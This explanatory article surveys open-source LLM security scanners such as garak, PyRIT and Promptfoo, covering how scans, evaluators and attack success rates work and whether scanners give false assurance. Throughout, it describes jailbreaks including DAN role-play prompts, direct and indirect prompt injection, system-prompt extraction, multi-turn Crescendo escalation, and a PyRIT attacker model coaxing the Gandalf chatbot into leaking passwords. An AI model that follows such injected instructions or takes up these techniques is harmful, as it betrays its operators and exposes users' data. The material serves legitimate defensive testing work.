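# Open-source LLM security scanners and whether they make deployed systems safer

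## What LLM security scanners are and how a scan works

An LLM security scanner is a program that automatically tests a system built on a large language model (LLM) for security faults. It sends the system, called the target, many attack prompts, which are messages written to make the target do something it should not. It then checks the replies and reports how many attacks worked. The target may be a bare model, an application or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools). The best-known scanners, including garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo and Giskard, are free and open source. Some of these tools are called red-teaming frameworks, after the practice of attacking one's own side to find its weaknesses, but *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) groups them all as scanners and finds that they share one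 basic design.

Suppose a travel company is about to put a customer-service chatbot, built on a commercial model, on its website. The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that an operator gives the model before any customer writes, tells it to help only with bookings. The model can also call tools, which are functions in the company's own software that look up bookings, issue refunds and send email. Two days before release, an engineer installs a free scanner and runs it on the chatbot. The scanner works unattended, sending 200 attack prompts and then printing a score.

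### What can go wrong

The chatbot might be vulnerable to a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to comply with a request it is meant to refuse. For instance, a visitor could ask for dangerous instructions as part of a role-play and get an answer under the travel company's logo.

Prompt injection places instructions in text the model reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of its operator. The attacker can type the instructions into the chat window (direct injection) or leave them in a document, web page or email that the model will read later (indirect injection). *AI security testing*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gives the example of a support ticket with white text on a white background that tells the system to fetch a database password and put it in the answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) attributes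 the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases, exploits a similar flaw.

Data leakage means that the system reveals something confidential, such as another customer's booking or its own system prompt. System prompts can be easy to extract. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain models and datasets. In tool misuse, the attacker gets the model to call a function for a harmful purpose, such as issuing a refund that the travel company doesn't owe.

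Practitioners put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for LLM applications. OWASP (2026) also checked the list against thousands of real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that a ranking by raw incidents would have left prompt injection out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams defending against it so heavily that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but it also makes the public record of little use for checking whether a prompt injection test covers the attacks that matter.

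What counts as a fault depends on the operator. Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming* counts it as a failure when a customer-service agent recommends a competitor or helps the user with unrelated work, though neither would be a fault in a general assistant. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) even argue in *garak*, the paper that introduced the scanner of that name, that a model without a policy has no failure modes. Every scanner comes with its developers' assumptions about policy, and the travel company has to replace them with its own before the results mean much.

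### The stages of a scan

An engineer begins a scan by connecting the scanner to either the model alone or the finished chatbot with its system prompt, filters and tools. garak works with either. OWASP advises testing the finished system through the interface that customers' messages will use, with the same model version, tools and permissions as in production. Testing only the model would leave out filters that might stop an attack and tools, such as one for issuing refunds, that an attacker could use to cost the company money.

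Next she selects attack prompts, usually by type of fault. Promptfoo's *Architecture* separates the content of an attack from how it is delivered, so the same attempt to see a stranger's booking can be sent as a plain question, in encoded form or over several messages. OWASP recommends such variations because a filter that detects one wording may miss another.

The scanner sends the prompts and records every response. Because a model's response to the same prompt can vary, OWASP recommends running the test several times. A part of the scanner called the evaluator then decides whether each attack succeeded. Some tools call it a detector, scorer, grader or judge. In garak, each group of attack prompts has its own list of evaluators. The evaluator labels each response, in the simplest case with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the scanner adds up the labels and writes a report. garak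 also logs the prompt and response behind every response labeled a success. This log is probably more useful to an engineer than the score, because she can read it and see whether she agrees with the labels.

### Where the attack prompts come from

Many scanners use a fixed set of attack prompts that their developers collected from research papers and from jailbreaks circulating online. A fixed set takes few resources to run, and a team can send the same prompts again after a fix. But it becomes outdated as model developers train newer models on known attacks, so a target may resist a familiar wording and still fail against a new one. Derczynski and colleagues, whose own tool relies heavily on prepared prompts, compare this to what happens with old datasets, where scores keep improving while the data represent less and less of the real problem.

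The alternative is to have another language model write the attack prompts during the scan. This attacker model can start from a description of the target, so the travel chatbot gets hostile questions about bookings and refunds. In some tools it also reads the target's refusals and tries again. That brings the scan a little closer to an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to a particular target's defences. This method takes more computing, and a second scan will not contain the same prompts as the first.

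An attack can be single-turn, where the scanner sends one prompt and judges one reply, or multi-turn, where it carries on a conversation with the target. NIST describes a multi-turn method called Crescendo, which starts with harmless-looking questions and gradually works up to the forbidden one. OWASP warns that good single-turn results do not predict how a target will hold up over a session, since a restriction that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth. Multi-turn scans also depend more on the evaluator. Brokman and colleagues note that in PyRIT the evaluator decides after each reply whether to continue the dialogue, so if it mistakes a refusal for a success, it ends the attack early as well as recording the wrong result.

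### From labels to a score

A rule-based evaluator searches the response for fixed words or patterns. OWASP's guide, for example, pairs a request for somebody's phone number with a check for any series of digits. Such a check costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same response the same label, but it would also flag a booking reference. An LLM evaluator uses a language model to judge whether the attack succeeded, usually with written criteria. It can distinguish a phone number from a booking reference, but it is slower and more expensive, and it can apply its instructions incorrectly.

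The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the evaluator marks as successful. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write it as an average of labels:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, yᵢ)

N is the number of attempts, xᵢ is the i-th attack prompt, yᵢ is the target's response to it, and E is the evaluator, which returns 1 or 0. The formula includes E to show that a different evaluator can give a different ASR for the same prompts and responses, which is easy to miss when a report gives only a percentage.

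Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful person who read all 200 responses from the travel company's scan would find 20 successful attacks, a true rate of 10%. The scanner's rule-based evaluator counts every response without a refusal phrase as a success, and it marks 46. In 14 of these, the chatbot complied with the attack. In the other 32, it harmlessly changed the subject and offered help with a booking. The evaluator also misses 6 real successes in which the chatbot apologised before complying. The scanner reports an ASR of 46/200, or 23%.

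The engineer now runs an LLM evaluator over the same 200 stored responses. It marks 24 of them, 18 correctly and 6 incorrectly, so the ASR drops to 12% even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

Sorting the rule-based evaluator's labels by whether they were right gives four outcomes:

| | Attack really succeeded | Attack really failed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator marks a success | 14 (true positives) | 32 (false positives) |
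| Evaluator marks a failure | 6 (false negatives) | 148 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of real faults that a scanner flags, and it comes from the left-hand column: 14 out of 20, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, from the right-hand column: 32 out of 180, or about 18%. For the LLM evaluator the figures are 90% and about 3%. Together with the true rate they determine the score:

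reported ASR = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

For the rule-based evaluator, that is 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.178 × 0.90, which gives the 23% in the report. Because of the second term, if the company repaired all 20 faults and the evaluator kept making mistakes at the same rate, the next scan would still report about 36 successful attacks, down from 46.

Recall in this table covers only the attacks the scanner sent. If none of the 200 prompts tested the fault that lets a customer see a stranger's booking, that fault appears in none of the four cells, even though the scanner missed it.

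Some tools and papers count attack goals instead of attempts, and count a goal as achieved if any attempt at it succeeds. This can change the score as much as the evaluator does. If the 200 prompts were 40 goals in five wordings each, the 20 real successes would still be 10% of attempts. The rate per goal would be 10% if those successes all fell on 4 goals, and 50% if they were spread over 20.

A small published scan shows how an evaluator's mistake can change the result. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), by a consultant at the security firm NVISO, describes a deliberately vulnerable chatbot with tools for weather, company documents and email. The test user had permission to use only the weather tool, and only the model itself enforced this. Promptfoo's evaluator scored the chatbot as passing 93.33% of the tests. The consultant then read the responses, found one successful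 attack that the evaluator had missed, and corrected the figure to 86.66%. Those percentages fit 15 tests, so the one wrong label had halved the ASR from two in 15 to one in 15.

A clean scan is one that reports no successful attacks, or fewer than a limit set in advance. *Red teaming*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, tells users not to treat a clean scan as proof of safety, because the scores come from an LLM evaluator and a finite set of cases. A team that treats it as proof has false assurance, which is confidence in a system's security that the test does not justify.

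### What a scanner is not

The word "scanner" comes from ordinary IT security. A conventional vulnerability scanner identifies which software a machine runs, and in which version, and looks the version up in a list of known flaws. Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on a related tool, the network scanner Nmap, which sends packets to machines and analyses what comes back. No comparable list exists for chatbots that are vulnerable to attack prompts. A version match holds until someone installs the update, whereas a successful attack prompt is one observation of a system that may answer differently next time. A filter for that one wording also does nothing about its paraphrases. The travel company needs both kinds of tool, since garak does not deal with weak access controls or code execution in the wider system. In NVISO's chatbot, the sound repair would be an ordinary permission check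 in the code that runs the tools.

A guardrail is a filter that checks customers' messages or the model's replies while the chatbot is in service and blocks the ones it classes as harmful. A scanner runs before release, or at intervals afterwards, and can test the guardrail and the rest of the system, but it doesn't block anything. NIST cautions that guardrails can themselves be attacked and may fail in the same cases as the model they protect. An LLM evaluator could plausibly share that weakness, because it does much the same job on the stored responses.

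Benchmarks are harder to distinguish from scanners, because both produce a percentage. A benchmark compares models by giving them the same tasks under the same conditions. A scan looks for weaknesses in one system, using attack prompts and settings chosen by the person running it. Derczynski and colleagues call it pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because users customise each run and the same output can be dangerous in one context and irrelevant in another. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a page of its developer documentation that recommends Promptfoo, presents attacks like these as a complement to ordinary quality tests.

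A human red team is a group of people who attack the system with the operator's permission. They can spend a week on one promising idea, or notice that two harmless functions cause harm when combined. Derczynski and colleagues designed garak to support human assessment, arguing that nobody can list every vulnerability of even a single model. NIST covers both broad automated tests and targeted attacks by experts, and adds that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find.

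### Scanners that read files

Another kind of scanner checks the skills and MCP servers that AI agents use. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. If the travel company rebuilds its chatbot as an agent and adds a skill from a public registry, it also takes on whatever the skill's author put in the folder. Koc and Paz (2026) collected 67,453 skills from one such registry for *ClawHub Security Signals*. They regard agent skills as a security boundary separate from model safety and from malware detection in software packages.

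Scanners for skills read the files before an agent loads them, because a skill cannot respond to attack prompts on its own and a malicious script may already have run by the time the skill is loaded. The Cisco Skill Scanner, one of the tools that *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) compares, matches files against signatures of known malicious patterns, inspects source and compiled code, and infers from the code how a script would behave. It can also use a language model to interpret the skill's meaning.

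That last step matters because the dangerous part of a skill may be a sentence of plain English. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports a test of three conventional code scanners on 100 skills, half of them vulnerable. Their recall was between 58% and 68% overall, but zero for prompt injection in the written instructions. The researchers' own scanner, which adds patterns specific to skills and an LLM check, had 78.6% recall on those injections. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) notes that skill scanners can still miss an instruction inside a picture because they mainly examine text and code.

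Scanning an MCP server takes a mixture of methods. The server's tool descriptions enter the model's context as text, and an attacker can plant instructions in them, so a scanner can check them much as it checks a skill. But the server is also a running program that may have ordinary web flaws such as SQL injection, so OWASP recommends conventional security tests for it.

For file scanners, recall and the false positive rate are defined as before, but for skills or servers instead of responses. It is hard to know which skills are really malicious. *Context Matters* (2026) treats scanner results only as alerts, for lack of a reliable collection of known malicious skills to check them against. Chen and Ji (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, instead built their own test set of 2,266 adversarial skills with 16 types of attack. Recall on such a set is easy to calculate, but it covers only the faults that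 researchers thought to plant, and an attacker may think of others.

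## The main open-source tools and how each one works

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can reach and what would count as harm. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and argues that each one has a threat model built into its design. It compares choosing a tool to a bank hiring people to test its vault. Giving them lockpicks tests the locks, while giving them personnel files tests whether someone can talk an employee into opening the door. A bank that worries about one and tests the other may get a false sense of security. Similarly, a scanner that only types hostile messages into the travel company's chat window doesn't test how the chatbot handles instructions hidden in an email it reads.

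CSET places the tools on a scale from benchmark-style tools to evaluation harnesses. Benchmark-style tools come with their own prompts and scoring, so they are quick to run but hard to adapt. Harnesses provide the software for running tests, but users write the tests themselves. Even with a harness, a team that cannot program is mostly limited to the threat models that the developers supplied.

### garak

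NVIDIA's garak has a large library of attack prompts, grouped into probes that each test for one kind of weakness. One run can send thousands of prompts. Its evaluators are called detectors. Optional components called buffs can alter a prompt before it reaches the target, for example by paraphrasing or encoding it.

One well-known family of probes uses "DAN" prompts, short for "do anything now", which tell the model to play a character without restrictions. The matching detector searches the response for strings such as "DAN", "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken". Another probe asks for code and checks whether the model recommends software packages that do not exist, since an attacker could register an invented name and fill the package with malware. Its detector looks up each name in a public package index, such as PyPI for Python. This detector is much more reliable because it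 checks a fact, whereas a model can print "Developer Mode" and then do nothing harmful. For faults that cannot be found by searching for particular strings, such as toxic language, garak uses classifiers, small models trained to recognise one type of text.

garak can also write attacks as it goes. Derczynski and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on conversations in which people had got a chatbot to misbehave. It reads the target's latest reply and writes the next message. In their 2024 tests it drew toxic replies from one older open model, OPT 6.7B, 26.7% of the time and from GPT-4 2.9% of the time. They warn that the training conversations are public and that developers have already used them to make models safer. Against a model from 2026, this particular attacker would probably achieve very little.

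CSET uses garak as its typical example of a benchmark-style tool, although garak's developers reject benchmarking as a use for it. Both descriptions are fair. With its default settings, garak runs prepared prompts and reports a success rate for each probe, as a benchmark does. But its developers want engineers to choose their own probes and explore the failures. They also point out that the headline results depend on whether garak groups them by OWASP's top ten or by another list of risks, so the travel company could get two different-looking reports from the same responses.

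The attacker in garak's threat model talks to the model directly and mostly uses known tricks. In 2024, all of garak's probes were in English. NVIDIA now says garak covers more than 120 categories of vulnerability, but it still treats human red teaming as a critical part of deciding whether to release its own models.

### PyRIT

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, is a library of components that security specialists use to script attacks. It began as one-off scripts that Microsoft's AI red team wrote for its own work. In *PyRIT*, Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) report that the team had used it in more than 100 operations, including the release of Microsoft's Phi-3 models.

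To test whether a target will reveal a stranger's booking, a PyRIT user writes a request for it and passes the request through one or more converters, which change its form. Simple converters swap letters for digits or put the text into Morse code. Others have a language model translate the request or make it more persuasive, and some turn it into an image or speech. A script called an orchestrator sends the result to the target. An evaluator, which PyRIT calls a scorer, then judges the response using fixed rules, a classifier or a language model. PyRIT stores the original request beside the converted one so that a colleague can later see what the garbled text meant.

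The orchestrator can also let an attacker model run the conversation. Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated this on Gandalf, a public game in which a chatbot guards a password and gains extra defences at each of ten levels. They told GPT-4o to get the password without asking for it directly, and suggested having the chatbot put extra characters between the letters of important words. GPT-4o posed as an ally in distress, and on the first level the chatbot revealed the password with a space after each letter. A search for the exact password would have missed this, but the LLM evaluator detected it. PyRIT obtained the passwords for the first four levels. This result is modest, and the researchers had to write a connector and scorers specifically for the game, but the same setup works with a stronger attacker model.

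PyRIT also includes published attack methods. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, an attacker model tries several variations of a prompt, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. PyRIT scripts can test indirect prompt injection too, because they can send an email or place text on a web page. The tool is designed for people who can write Python and already have an attack in mind. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from the same Microsoft team, describes a shift from fully manual probing to red teaming "supported by automation".

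Microsoft has since moved PyRIT closer to a ready-made scanner. Its developers rewrote large parts of the package in version 0.10.0. Microsoft's *Releases* page describes the new structure as the foundation for automated red teaming with a single command, `pyrit_scan`.

### Promptfoo and Giskard

Promptfoo grew out of ordinary software testing. The engineer writes a configuration file that names the target, lists the tests and sets the conditions a good response must meet, called assertions. These range from checking for a fixed string to having a language model judge the response. In its guide *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo*, OpenAI (2026) recommends keeping the file with the application's code and running it in continuous integration (CI), which repeats a project's tests automatically whenever a developer makes a change.

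For a security scan with Promptfoo, the engineer describes the application and selects the types of fault to look for. A language model writes attack prompts to fit, and an LLM grader judges the responses. If a developer at the travel company rewrites the system prompt and the chatbot starts revealing other people's bookings, a scan run that day may catch it. Promptfoo therefore protects against the company's own mistakes as much as against attackers. An automatic pass or fail depends heavily on the grader, though. In its guide for developers moving their tests to Promptfoo, OpenAI tells them to validate any grader they recreate, especially one that uses a language model, before relying on it for pass-or-fail decisions.

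Giskard, from the French company of the same name, likewise builds tests from a description of the application. A language model reads the description, writes hostile or misleading questions suited to that business, and judges the answers. Derczynski and colleagues, who develop a competing tool, described Giskard in 2024 as lacking a security focus and having a small set of probes. Their assessment is now two years old. The company sells a red-teaming platform alongside its free library.

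Generated tests fit the target much better than a fixed list does, but they depend on how the engineer describes it. If she calls the chatbot a booking assistant and forgets to mention that it can issue refunds, the language model may not generate a test that attempts a fraudulent refund.

### CyberSecEval

CyberSecEval, from Meta, mainly tests whether a model writes insecure code. In these tests, the user is a developer making an innocent request, and the harm comes later, when someone exploits the program the model helped write. The travel company would learn little from running it on its chatbot but might well run it on the model its own programmers use.

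*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) bases its tests on a program called the Insecure Code Detector, which has 189 rules for recognising 50 types of insecure practice in eight programming languages. One such practice in C is calling `strcpy`, which copies text without checking whether it fits in the space provided, so an attacker may be able to overwrite other parts of memory. To make a test, the detector finds a call like this in real open-source code. CyberSecEval then gives the model being tested the ten preceding lines and asks it to continue. In a second version, another language model turns the surrounding code into a written instruction, and the model being tested has to write the program from that. The detector then checks the new code for known insecure practices, and the main score is the share of tests in which it finds none.

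A model that writes useless code could do well on that measure, so CyberSecEval also compares the output with the original code as a rough check on quality. Across seven models from Meta and OpenAI, the detector flagged 30% of the responses on average. Models that were better at coding tended to have more responses flagged, perhaps because they had learned more of the insecure patterns in their training data.

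Bhatt and colleagues checked the detector by labelling 50 responses per language by hand. They found that 96% of the responses it flagged were insecure (its precision) and that it flagged 79% of the insecure responses (its recall). If those figures hold across all the tests, the true share of insecure responses was closer to 36% (0.30 × 0.96 / 0.79) than to 30%. The same rules also both select the tests and mark the answers, so CyberSecEval is not designed to test practices for which the detector has no rule, and the hand-labelling does not remove this limitation. In *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, Hariharan, Majid and colleagues call the suite a useful contribution but find its key drawbacks in this insecure-code detection.

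A second group of prompts contains 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. Security specialists wrote sentence fragments, a program combined them, and a language model made the resulting prompts more varied. A separate LLM judged whether each response would help an attacker. By this measure, the seven models complied with 53% of the requests on average.

The developer Simon Willison objected at the time that the first version left out prompt injection, which he considered far more important than insecure code or help for attackers. He suspected that Meta, like everyone else, didn't know how to fix it. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), Meta published three papers on the suite between December 2023 and August 2024, each adding new kinds of test. Meta says the latest version, version 4, adds a test of whether an AI agent can repair vulnerable code.

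The code is free to reuse, so more than one implementation exists. The UK AI Security Institute's adaptation of *CyberSecEval 4* includes prompt injection in several languages and simulated phishing conversations, but leaves out the code-repair test and a test of autonomous attacks until they have "more grounded implementations". Reports of CyberSecEval 4 results should name the implementation used.

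### AI-Infra-Guard, DeepTeam and Inspect

Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard combines three scanners. The first is a conventional vulnerability scanner for the software that runs or serves a model, the second inspects MCP servers and agent skills for malicious or unsafe content, and the third sends jailbreak prompts to a model. Together they give it the broadest threat model of any tool here. A good result from one scanner is not evidence about what the others test, so a team should not merge the results into one verdict. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison of 16 products, repeats the project's warning that its web platform has no authentication. If a company exposed the platform to the internet, strangers could run a security scanner on its network.

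DeepTeam, a Python tool from Confident AI, uses one language model to write attacks on models and agents and another to judge the responses. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is CSET's typical example of a harness. It gives researchers a common way to test many kinds of AI system, but they have to supply the test data and often write their own code. Someone has to choose any threat model that an Inspect test uses, which is an advantage only if the team knows what it is looking for.

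### The tools side by side

On November 9, 2026, Agent Security Index took the release and commit dates below from GitHub, which hosts the code. A commit is a recorded change to the code.

| Tool | Owner and licence | What it tests | How it makes prompts | Evaluator | Latest release; last commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA; Apache 2.0 | Models and chat systems | Mostly a prepared library | Rules and classifiers | v0.17.1, Oct 16, 2026; Nov 6, 2026 |
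| PyRIT | Microsoft; MIT | Models and applications, including images and sound | User's script, converters, attacker model | Rules, classifiers or LLM | v1.1.0, Sep 4, 2026; Nov 9, 2026 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI; MIT | LLM applications and agents | LLM, from a description | Rules and LLM | 0.125.1, Oct 25, 2026; Nov 9, 2026 |
| Giskard | Giskard; Apache 2.0 | LLM applications and agents | LLM, from a description | Mainly LLM | giskard-agents v1.0.6, Oct 25, 2026; Nov 9, 2026 |
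| CyberSecEval | Meta; MIT | Models, especially for coding | Open-source code and combined fragments | Code rules; LLM for attack requests | Version 4 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent; Apache 2.0 | AI servers, MCP servers, skills and models | Jailbreak prompts; none for file and version checks | Version matching and LLM | v4.6.9, Nov 5, 2026; Nov 5, 2026 |
| DeepTeam | Confident AI; Apache 2.0 | Models and agents | LLM | LLM | v1.0.9, Nov 12, 2025; Oct 23, 2026 |
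| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute; MIT | Models and agents | User supplies them | User's choice | 0.3.288, Nov 7, 2026; Nov 9, 2026 |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are both permissive licences. They let anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products.

### How the tools judge responses

Most of these tools can use a language model as an evaluator, and CSET found the same in its wider sample of 23 tools. Five of the 23 only helped testers, for example by generating prompts. The other 18 could run tests directly on a target, and more than half of those used AI to judge the responses. CSET found none with explicit infrastructure for people to score responses during the test, and no discussion in the tools' documentation of how reliable the AI scores were. CSET located the tools through members of the red-teaming community, so the proportions may not hold for all existing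 tools.

Because the tool lacks human scoring, an engineer can still read the stored responses, as the consultant at NVISO did, but she has to organise that work herself. If three colleagues label the travel chatbot's 200 responses and disagree about 15 of them, she needs somewhere to record the disagreements and a way to recalculate the score. A team under time pressure will probably skip this work and accept the percentage the tool reports.

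Some developers have discussed reliability in research papers, which an engineer who installs a tool two days before a release is unlikely to read. Bhatt and colleagues published error rates for both of CyberSecEval's evaluators. Derczynski and colleagues warn that measuring garak's detectors precisely may require hand-labelled responses from each new target model, because every model phrases things differently. The documentation may be improving. OpenAI's advice to validate graders appeared in a practical guide for developers. garak added confidence intervals for its attack success rates in version 0.14.1, according to the software directory AppSec Santa.

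CSET also objects to automated attackers on the grounds that generative AI lacks the creativity red teaming needs, but more recent evidence counts against this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that OpenAI uses an attacker model called GPT-Red to harden its own models against prompt injection, and considers it too effective to release. Free tools can use stronger attacker models as they become available, but companies may not release the specialised ones they build.

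### Upkeep and the limits of free editions

A fixed set of attacks needs regular additions, but CSET notes that many existing tools have no active developer. The largest projects are actively maintained, with five of the eight tools in the table showing changes within three days of November 9. Activity varies among the smaller projects. DeepTeam had gone almost a year without a release, although its developers were still changing the code in October. Agent Security Index also lists FuzzyAI, which tests models for jailbreaks, and promptmap, which tests a single application for prompt injection. Neither had a release on GitHub. FuzzyAI's last commit was in February 2026, and promptmap's was in December 2025.

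These dates are only a rough guide. A commit may only correct a spelling mistake, and a research benchmark may be better left unchanged so that results stay comparable. A year without new prompts is more serious for a scanner that relies on known jailbreaks.

Free editions can also have limits. Promptfoo's allows up to 10,000 probes a month, which is enough for 50 scans if each of the travel company's 200 attack prompts counts as one probe. A busy team that scans on every code change could use those up in a couple of weeks, and presumably sooner with multi-turn attacks. The company might then run a smaller scan on each change and save the full one for releases.

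### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. The parties did not disclose the price. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, the start-up had raised more than $23 million and was reportedly valued at $86 million after a July 2025 funding round. By November, Agent Security Index listed Promptfoo as part of OpenAI.

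The purchase gives OpenAI a conflict of interest. Promptfoo tests OpenAI's models and those of its competitors, and customers may use the results to choose between them. OpenAI could delay adding an attack that works unusually well on its own models, or write grading instructions that suit the way those models respond. Even without bad faith, engineers who work next to one company's models will tend to notice and fix problems with those models first.

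Neither OpenAI nor Promptfoo's founders addressed this conflict directly when they announced the deal. OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo went a little further, saying that Promptfoo would remain open source and "continue to support a diverse range of providers and models". They also argued that access to OpenAI's research would improve the tool, which is plausible, since a model's developer knows more about its weaknesses than outsiders do. But supporting a competitor's model only means that Promptfoo can connect to it, and doesn't guarantee that it will test every company's models equally thoroughly.

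The open licence offers some protection because outsiders can read the published code, compare versions and continue the project separately if they dislike where OpenAI takes it. But they cannot make OpenAI add its best new attacks, such as GPT-Red, which it has kept private.

In June, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Evals, its hosted service for testing the quality of model outputs, and named Promptfoo as the replacement. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, existing tests became read-only on October 31, with shutdown scheduled for November 30. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, warns that a test can stop running while the release process still shows a pass. The move does not make these customers' testing less independent, because they were already using a product that OpenAI owned. They now have a file they can run on their own machines against any supplier's model.

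Like OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and Tencent all develop models as well as the scanners in the table. Their record gives some reassurance about the scores. Bhatt and colleagues at Meta reported that CodeLlama-34b-instruct, Meta's own model and the most capable coder they tested, passed only 75% of the insecure-code tests. An owner's influence over which threats a tool covers is harder to spot, because a missing test produces no bad score. Willison already considered prompt injection the bigger problem, so he noticed that it was missing from CyberSecEval. A less experienced team could partly compensate by running a second scanner from a different owner, and by listing the attacks it fears most before looking at what either tool offers.

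## Three views of what the scanners do for security

People who build and use LLM scanners disagree about how much good the scanners do. Some argue that scanners raise the minimum amount of testing a system gets, and others that they create false assurance. Still others value them for finding faults but reject them as a way to certify that a system is secure. Some people hold more than one of these views. Derczynski and colleagues, for instance, want non-specialists to scan their models but warn against treating the results as a benchmark.

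### Scanners raise the minimum

Many teams without a scanner would test nothing. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial for Red Hat's developer site, describes a hypothetical team that has already released an internal chatbot when its security colleagues ask whether anyone has tested it for jailbreaks. The team has to look up the word, and it wants a test it can run immediately on hardware it already owns. Hiring outsiders for basic automated testing starts at $25,000, according to Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, while garak is free apart from the cost of computing.

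Derczynski and colleagues had teams like this in mind. They write that before garak, even experienced security staff relied on researchers to publish their attack code, which often needed heavy modification to work on another model. Practical knowledge circulated on Twitter and Discord, and skilled testers were scarce. garak collects published attacks in one program, and anyone who discovers a new one can add it for others to run. Attackers can run it too, but the developers expect systems to become safer overall as people report the weaknesses they find. Lopez Munoz and colleagues likewise say that PyRIT makes advanced attacks from the research literature easier to use.

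The tools have also become easier to connect to applications. Walton (2026), a tester at the security firm TrustedSec, reports in *LLMHaxor Update* that a year earlier, using PyRIT on a client's application meant writing adapters first, but that garak and some newer tools now often need only a little work on the request format.

A scanner with a fixed set of prompts can be useful even if it catches only known attacks. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports that real attackers tend to prefer simple techniques to sophisticated ones, and that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on forums much more widely than those researchers compute by optimisation. It also borrows ordinary security's goal of making an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain. If a scan leads the travel company to block tricks that a customer could copy from a forum, the company has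 made some progress towards that goal, even if a specialist could still break in.

Sander Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, doubts that extra difficulty deters anyone. He runs HackAPrompt, a prompt injection competition that has collected more than 600,000 attacks. When his group held live challenges against guardrails, some people took longer to get through, but they didn't give up. But contestants are probably more persistent than casual attackers, whom guardrails may still deter.

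Scanners can also catch faults that reappear. The security company 8kSec recommends scanning on every change and blocking the release whenever the scan finds something new. No company could afford to have a human red team examine every edit to a system prompt.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues describe a larger cycle of testing and repair, which Microsoft used before releasing its Phi-3 models. Over six weeks, the red team prepared hundreds of prompts and tested candidate models in 15 categories of harm, including phishing and hate speech. The developers then trained the models further to correct the problems, and the red team tested them again. After several rounds, harmful responses were less common in every category. Some of the improvement may have come from the models learning to recognise the kinds of prompt in the test. Microsoft could also retrain its models, whereas the travel company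 rents one and can change only the system prompt, filters and tools around it.

### Scanners create false assurance

Critics often call shallow testing "security theatre". Bruce Schneier's *Beyond Security Theater* uses the term for measures that make people feel safer without improving their actual security, such as a guard who checks photo IDs in an office lobby. In an earlier defence of the practice, *In Praise of Security Theater*, Schneier allows that it can help when people feel less safe than they are, but does harm when they feel safer than they are.

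A scan is theatre, then, if it makes people who see the result more confident in the system without making the system harder to attack. This depends on how a company uses the scanner, so the same garak run could be theatre at one company and useful at another. The scan is not theatre if the travel company's engineer finds and closes a way to trigger false refunds, or if nobody becomes more confident after seeing the result.

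Researchers could test the charge more widely by giving scanners to half of a group of similar teams, asking every team how well it expects its system to withstand an attack, and then having independent testers attack all the systems. If the scanned systems held up better, scanning was not theatre. It might still have created false assurance if it raised the teams' confidence much more than it improved their security.

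The best-known version of the charge comes from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a study of AI red teaming in general by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They warn that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", where a company cites the exercise as assurance but gives no details of what it found or fixed. They studied six publicly documented exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, as well as 104 research papers and public comments sent to NIST. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what a report should contain. Some testers who were short of time kept returning to the same type of harm because it was easy to produce. All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and it was often hard to tell whether the developers had dealt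 with the problems.

They apply the phrase "security theatre" only to people who present red teaming as an answer to every risk, and they report that all six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They relied on what companies chose to disclose, and they did not measure anyone's confidence or any system's resistance to attack, so they showed how security theatre could arise but not that it had. The exercises mostly used human testers, so extending the criticism to scanners requires further argument.

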